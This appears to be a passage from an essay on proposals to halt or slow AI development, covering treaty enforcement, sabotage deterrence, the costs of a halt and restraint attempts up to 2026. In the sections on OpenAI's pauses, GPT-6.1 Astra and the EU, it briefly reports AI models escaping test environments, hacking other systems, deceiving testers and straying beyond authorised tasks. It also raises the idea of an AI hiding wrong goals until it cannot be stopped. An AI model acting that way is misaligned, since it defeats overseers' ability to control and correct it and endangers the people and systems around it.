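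Gan says these dates depend on inputs he chose. He assumed the value of each outcome, the cost of monitoring, the growth of compute and the chances of catastrophe, and he set the period for catching a cheating leader at 12 months. When he used the AI Futures Project's much higher estimate of the danger instead, cooperation worked only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather stay halted than restart, so its threat to restart would deter nobody. The finding that the window shrinks is much more reliable than any of the dates.

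The level of safety in the example is also low. At the start, monitoring needs only a 32 percent chance of catching a cheat in time, because that is enough to make cheating not worth the risk. A government that feared losing its independence would probably want more. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10 percent would take six times as much monitoring, over three times what either country would pay. The model also leaves out the risk that inspections reveal military secrets, a risk that has often prevented arms agreements.

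Plan A calls for a five-year halt, much longer than any of Gan's dates, and deliberately lets other countries catch up. In the model, this makes agreement harder because a follower with as much compute as the leader could close a six-month gap in 4.4 months, a window too short for cooperation at the baseline cost. The obvious remedy is to limit the number of chips as well as count them, since the window stops shrinking if compute stops growing.

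### Enforcement by threat of sabotage

Governments could also rely on the threat of sabotage. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes this and calls it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The threat could back up a treaty or partly replace one.

One important weakness of the nuclear analogy is that a country can wait for a nuclear attack before it retaliates, but it has to sabotage a rival's AI project before the project succeeds. A government must therefore decide when a project is close enough to success to justify sabotage, even though AI ability is hard to measure. It may start a war over an ordinary commercial model if it acts too early, or it may wait until copies of a dangerous model are already elsewhere.

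Leaders may also be unwilling to attack a nuclear power. Barnett replies that leaders worried enough to halt their own AI development would probably be worried enough to enforce the rules on others. That is plausible once a treaty is in place, but less so when no state has halted. Without a treaty, the threat of attack also gives every state a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, which would make later inspections harder.

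Plan A includes a narrower threat, Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes it as a version of the same idea. If the deal collapsed, countries would destroy the data centres built since it began. Everyone would know in advance which buildings would be destroyed, which would reduce the risk of misjudgement. But governments would have to destroy some of the most valuable property in the world just as they had stopped trusting one another.

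### The case against halting

A halt could lead to deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. If superintelligence would end all human death as soon as it arrived, which is a very generous assumption, each year of delay would allow about 60 million deaths, or 0.75 percent of the world's 8 billion people. If only people alive today are counted, a ten-year halt would be worthwhile if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about 7.5 percentage points, and a thirty-year halt if it lowered the risk by more than about 22. If superintelligence would prevent only one death in ten, these thresholds fall to 0.75 and about 2.2 percentage points.

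Scher and colleagues say many experts put the risk of extinction at around 10 percent. At that level of risk, a halt of a few years seems worthwhile if it removes much of the danger. A halt of several decades is harder to justify unless one thinks the danger is greater, expects less benefit from AI, or gives some weight to future generations.

Delay also prolongs other dangers that advanced AI might reduce, such as pandemics and nuclear war. Astral Codex Ten accepts this and concludes that a delay should last decades at most. Kokotajlo told Semafor that his group are "not exactly de-growthers", and in the Plan A story the economy is growing by about 85 percent a year by the early 2030s. No large economy has ever grown nearly that fast, so the story is a weak reason to think a halt would do little economic harm. The draft treaty is more reassuring, because it allows exceptions for medical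 AI and self-driving cars and lets people keep using the models they already have.

Another objection is that people learn to manage technology by trying things and correcting mistakes. Séb Krier, a critic quoted in *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, thinks the plan settles too much in advance and leaves little room for this. The response says he has misread the plan. Kokotajlo gave Rodriguez and Cox a better answer, that a capable AI with the wrong goals might hide them until nobody could stop it, when it would be too late to correct the mistake.

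A halt would give its enforcers a great deal of power. They would know where every large group of chips was, approve training runs and question researchers about their work. The United States and China would each have a veto over rules for everyone else, and a government could easily use these powers against its critics. Scher and colleagues admit the danger but think the alternative is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could leave ten or fewer people in control of the most powerful technology in history. They propose keeping the enforcers' authority narrow and making their decisions public.

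This reply is strong if superintelligence is close. If it is several decades away, people would live under the controls for a long time to prevent something still far off. Plan A avoids some of this problem by keeping research public, but it says little about who would settle disputes. Responding to the critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, one of Plan A's authors calls the arrangement "relatively structureless" and says countries would have to handle problems case by case.

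The end of a halt could be more dangerous than its beginning. Kokotajlo expects that if a deal collapsed, developers might have 10 or even 100 times as much compute as when the deal started. At the growth rate Gan assumes, compute would grow about 1,000-fold in five years. Developers could then race through several generations of AI before researchers had time to study any of them. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* adds that developers could start using all the algorithms regulators had forbidden, and that more companies and countries would by then be able to join the race.

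How much harm a failed halt could do depends on how dangerous AI development already was. Forethought's version of the essay points out that someone who already thinks extinction is 99 percent likely would expect a faster race to add little risk. But for someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and expects a shortage of compute to keep progress gradual, a failed halt could turn a fairly safe path into a very dangerous one.

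Destroying the new data centres would remove much of the extra compute, but the published algorithms would remain. Limiting chip production from the start would be more reliable, because nobody would have to destroy anything during a crisis, but it would leave people with less computing power for the AI systems they were still allowed to use.

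## Attempts to restrain AI so far

No government has ordered a halt to AI development, and none has adopted the draft treaty or Plan A. But companies and governments have restrained AI in many smaller ways since 2022. The table groups these attempts by what people held back and includes a verdict on whether each one changed the pace of development, changed only its terms (the conditions under which developers train, release or sell models), or had no measurable effect. These verdicts are uncertain because nobody can observe how fast AI would have advanced without these attempts.

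| Attempt | What people held back | Effect so far |
|---|---|---|
| Call for a six-month pause (2023) | Training | Nothing measurable |
| Developers' safety policies (since 2023) | Training and release | Terms |
| OpenAI's two pauses (2026) | Training | Pace, briefly and at one company |
| Limited access to Anthropic's Mythos (2026) | Release | Terms |
| OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra (2026) | Release | Pace of one company's releases, by two months at most |
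| US voluntary review and accord (2026) | Release | Terms |
| EU powers over general-purpose models (2026) | Release | Terms |
| Reported pause in cryptography research (2026) | Research | Terms, and perhaps the pace in one field |
| US export controls on chips (since 2022) | Sales of chips, and so training in China | Pace, in China |
| UN talks on autonomous weapons (since 2014) | Use | Nothing measurable |
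| US–China talks (since 2024) | Use | Nothing measurable |
| Paris Call and UN appeal (2026) | Nothing specific yet | Nothing measurable |
| Local opposition to data centres | Computing power | Pace of building, with no measurable effect on models |

### Stopping training

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a charity that works on catastrophic risks, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, for at least six months. The signatories asked governments to impose the pause if companies did not agree to one quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk, but no leading company stopped. Musk announced his own AI company within four months. By mid-2025 the research group Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models trained at about GPT-4's scale or above.

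At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen AI companies promised not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. Such promises are harder to keep when rivals do not stop. OpenAI's policy, as revised in 2025, lets the company relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training whenever its safety measures fell behind its models. In February 2026 it dropped that promise and began to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

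With these exceptions, companies have made step 3 of the argument from weapons part of their policies. The exceptions are reasonable for a player in a stag hunt who expects the others to defect. But a company's promise to stop only if its rivals are careful gives them little reassurance, and each company decides for itself whether the others have been careful enough.

OpenAI then paused twice on its own. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reports that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gives a second reason, which was early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be good enough at hacking to reach the "Critical" level in the company's safety policy. OpenAI still released GPT-6 Astra less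 than four weeks later. The second pause came in September. On September 28, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document the safety of a large reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and reward, before continuing it.

Safety may not have been OpenAI's only motive for the pause. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that in September the company was so short of computing power that it stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. Pausing a training run can free computers for customers, so OpenAI may have given up less by pausing than it appeared to.

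The pauses are still evidence against the claim that no leading company can stop unless its rivals do, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that none can stop for long. The November release of GPT-6.2 doesn't show that the pauses did no commercial harm, because a pause in training mainly delays models due for release months later.

No formal agreement followed. In August, Siegler's *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (2026) compared the mood among developers to a motor race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow down and may not overtake. Unlike racing drivers, AI companies have no stewards to enforce the slowdown. Sam Altman has discussed a coordinated pause and three proposals for pacing the industry with his staff. According to The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, he will probably find it very hard to get every frontier developer to agree.

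Any common limit on capability also needs a common measure. OpenAI wants to use perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests, and has decided to publish how its own scores have changed. It wants the first safety check to cover how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). Different companies can compare perplexity scores, but perplexity is a poor guide to what a model could do if it escaped, and so far each company would be reporting its own score.

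### Holding back a release

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding flaws in software that the company did not sell it to the public. Mythos had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that many firewalls use. Anthropic gave more than 50 organisations access, with $100 million in credits, so that they could find and repair their own weaknesses first. The historian Niall Ferguson, who describes the scheme in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (Ferguson, 2026), thinks OpenAI's GPT-5.5 may have matched Mythos within weeks. He notes that OpenAI also offered its model first to people defending important systems. Both companies continued development, but they gave defenders some time to repair flaws.

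OpenAI went further and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. It had planned to release the model in October, with the ability to carry out more complex tasks with less human help, according to The News International's *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests* (2026). *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported the same day that testers had found more deception and more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

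GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November, so customers waited at most two months longer for a new model. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, the model already on sale, on most of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI gave up a finished product, which was costly and is good evidence that a safety test can stop a release. But OpenAI also set the passing standard, ran the tests and decided when a successor had passed, so outsiders have to trust that it would hold back a model again under more commercial pressure.

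The US government has moved reluctantly towards reviewing models before release. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI. In May President Trump postponed an order on reviewing new models, saying he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. On 2 June he signed a weaker version, under which some developers may voluntarily submit powerful models to the government 30 days before releasing them. Ferguson notes that the government's centre for testing AI has a budget of $10 million, less than the pay of some senior AI researchers.

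On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as self-regulation, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic told reporters it was only "a start". *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

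The government may be doing more in secret. VandeHei (2026) reported on 6 December, in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, that the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the United States, examines unreleased models much more closely than the public knew. He says the administration has rejected or pulled back several. If so, American officials can already stop a release, and they have more power than the voluntary order implies. But VandeHei does not identify the models, so outsiders cannot tell how long the delays lasted or whether safety was the reason.

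The European Union has the clearest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models*, August 2026). The strictest duties apply to models that pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. That threshold is ten times the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty, and the law does not ban training above it. A developer that passes it must assess the model's risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

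The Commission has not yet shown how it will use these powers. In December, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over AI agents that had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers think the law exempts such tests as research. If they are right, the law applies only once a model is on sale, not during the testing in which these agents escaped.

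Since 2023, China has required companies to pass a security assessment before offering many chatbots to the public, largely to control what the chatbots say about politics. A California law passed in 2025 requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety policies and report serious incidents. The governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024.

### A pause in code-breaking research

The most unusual case is a reported request to pause one line of research. Since the summer of 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google have told American officials that their models were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. According to VandeHei, the administration asked the companies to pause this work, partly because it feared China would steal the results, and it is unclear whether all of them did. The New York Times reported that the NSA wanted any further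 research to be done by a small team that worked closely with the agency (Faisal 2026, *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*).

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, though not in the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers (Anthropic, 2026). They said they had restricted access to the findings, would not publish their methods, and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks. They did not announce a pause, and three days later the NSA disputed reports that it had asked for one, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026). It is therefore uncertain whether there was a pause.

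The companies defended their research with an argument from the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser that slowing legitimate work will not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. The argument is stronger here than for most weapons because the weaknesses are mathematical facts that exist whether or not anyone looks for them. A company that stops looking leaves them for someone else to find first.

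Even so, a delay could be useful, because the owners of websites, banks and phones can replace the vulnerable encryption. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish changing their own systems in the first half of 2027, several years ahead of their original schedules. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that on 2 December the NSA told everyone to speed up, and that eight large technology companies backed the call. Keeping the methods secret for a year could prevent a great deal of harm, but only if people spend that year replacing old encryption.

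### Chips for China

In October 2022 the United States barred companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. It tightened the rules a year later and has since loosened some of them. Only the American side is showing restraint, because American companies give up sales they could have made, while China goes without chips it would like to buy. Export controls therefore test whether anyone can slow the spread of AI, but they are not evidence that a state will hold back willingly.

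American export controls on advanced chips have probably slowed Chinese developers. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company was short of advanced chips, not money. Anthropic says that with tighter controls the United States would have about 11 times as much computing power for AI as China. Anthropic lobbies for those controls and competes with Chinese companies, so its figure deserves some caution. Liang's complaint is better evidence because he had less reason to exaggerate the success of American policy.

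Smugglers also evade the controls. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. That would be enough for a frontier training run if one developer had them all, though smugglers probably spread them among many buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smuggling was happening, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*. Smuggling would make a halt harder to enforce, because inspectors would have to find the missing chips.

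### Limits on military use

Since 2014, governments have held talks at the United Nations on autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. The talks take place under the same 1980 convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. In 2019 the members agreed on eleven principles, including that people remain responsible for decisions to use such weapons. In 2023 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked for a treaty by 2026.

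By the end of 2025, members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons had not agreed on a treaty on autonomous weapons. That November, 156 states voted in a UN committee to finish the groundwork for negotiations, while five, including the United States and Russia, voted against. The convention works by consensus, so either country can block a treaty there. The negotiators' current mandate ends in 2026, when they report to a review conference.

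Most of the conditions that made earlier weapons agreements hold are missing for AI. Armies gave up little when they agreed not to use blinding lasers, but they would give up more by forgoing drones that find their own targets, because these keep working after the enemy jams their radio links. It is also hard to distinguish software that helps a pilot aim from software that chooses the target, and an inspector could not tell which a drone had by looking at it from outside. Meanwhile, the American defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a strategy in January 2026 to create an "AI-first" force.

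A company can also restrict how customers use its models. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the American military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The government ordered its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military. OpenAI said its contract had similar limits, but the case still shows how quickly a government can turn to a competitor when a single company refuses.

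China and the United States held their first official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 but announced no agreement. That November they agreed on one limit, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up anything it was known to want, and the promise does not affect how fast either develops AI. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep to this limit. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to help launch a retaliatory strike if its leaders were dead, and automation may appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground.

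### Declarations

Wider agreements have so far set no limits on AI development. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to share warnings about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common level of acceptable risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026).

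Two weeks later Guterres called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). It is too early to judge that appeal. Shared warnings could be useful even without limits, because governments that learn of the same accidents may come to similar views of the danger. The absence of the two leading countries from the Paris Call matters a good deal for that purpose.

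### Voters and data centres

In polls that Ferguson cites, two-thirds of Americans are concerned about how quickly AI is developing, and 76 percent think it needs regulation. Among Trump voters, the figures are 60 percent and almost 80 percent, respectively. Two-thirds of people aged 18 to 29 would prefer a slower pace, and older voters are even more likely to think AI is moving too fast.

Opinion of this kind has changed laws more than it has changed the work of AI laboratories. By June 2026, state legislators had introduced about 370 measures on AI that year, nearly a third of them in Republican-led chambers. Opponents of state rules had failed to get a federal ban on them through Congress, but they are well funded. Leading the Future, a political fund that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman supports, raised more than $125 million in a year. Polls also may not show how firmly voters hold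 their opinions, because few have yet had to choose between slower AI and something else they want.

Opposition has had its most concrete effect on data centre construction. In 2025 local campaigns blocked or delayed at least 48 projects worth $156 billion, according to Data Center Watch figures quoted by Ferguson. Ferguson expects four large technology companies to invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion over five years, so the blocked and delayed projects are worth between 9 and 20 percent of an average year of that spending. That is a large share, but the count includes projects that may still go ahead, and a company that loses one site can often build on another.

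Local opposition could become national, as it did with nuclear power. But data centres are easier to move than power stations, which have to be fairly near their customers. A model trained in one country can serve users in another. Most campaigners also have other aims, such as lower electricity bills, which companies can meet without training less AI. For now, President Trump supports rapid construction despite local objections.

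### Ferguson's case for détente

Ferguson sees two races with almost no rules, one among a handful of American companies and the other between the United States and China. He wants to end both by moving quickly to détente, the term for the easing of Cold War tensions that accompanied the arms control agreements of the 1970s.

Ferguson's argument starts from China's weakness. He compares the present to the years from 1945 to 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb. American officials speak openly of dominating AI, and models like Mythos could help them attack Chinese computer systems. Xi Jinping may therefore decide to act before the gap widens. China could gain control of Taiwan's chip factories without invading, by claiming the right to collect customs duties on the island's imports and challenging the United States to resist. Ferguson thinks such a crisis is much closer than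 most experts assume.

He wants the United States to restrain itself. The two superpowers would use their joint control of advanced AI to stop models as capable as Mythos from spreading, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. American companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public. He expects the two measures to reinforce each other, because companies would compete less ruthlessly if the superpowers were not racing.

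Ferguson's appeal to self-interest is his strongest point. The United States does not have to trust China to see that frightening China is dangerous. He also answers the claim that rivals never agree by pointing out that the United States and the Soviet Union reached agreements while still hostile.

Ferguson is less convincing about why China would accept limits now. He writes that the Soviet Union would not discuss limits until it had caught up, but that China should be more willing to talk because it is behind and feels vulnerable. China's refusal to negotiate over its nuclear arsenal suggests the opposite, since a state that is behind has good reason to fear a deal that keeps it there. China would probably want something in return, such as access to chips or a share of the technology, but Ferguson doesn't say what the United States should offer.

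The Cold War is also an awkward model for slowing development, because its agreements limited the number of missiles but did not stop engineers from improving them. Ferguson's plan has the same gap. It would restrain the release and spread of powerful models but leave the two leaders free to train better ones in private. It might still slow them indirectly, since investors pay for training partly because they expect the models to be sold to the public.

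Little time remains for the part of the plan that concerns the spread of AI. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it estimated that others, including developers of freely available models, would match it within 6 to 18 months. That period began in October 2026 and ends in October 2027. By comparison, diplomats took about three years to negotiate the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
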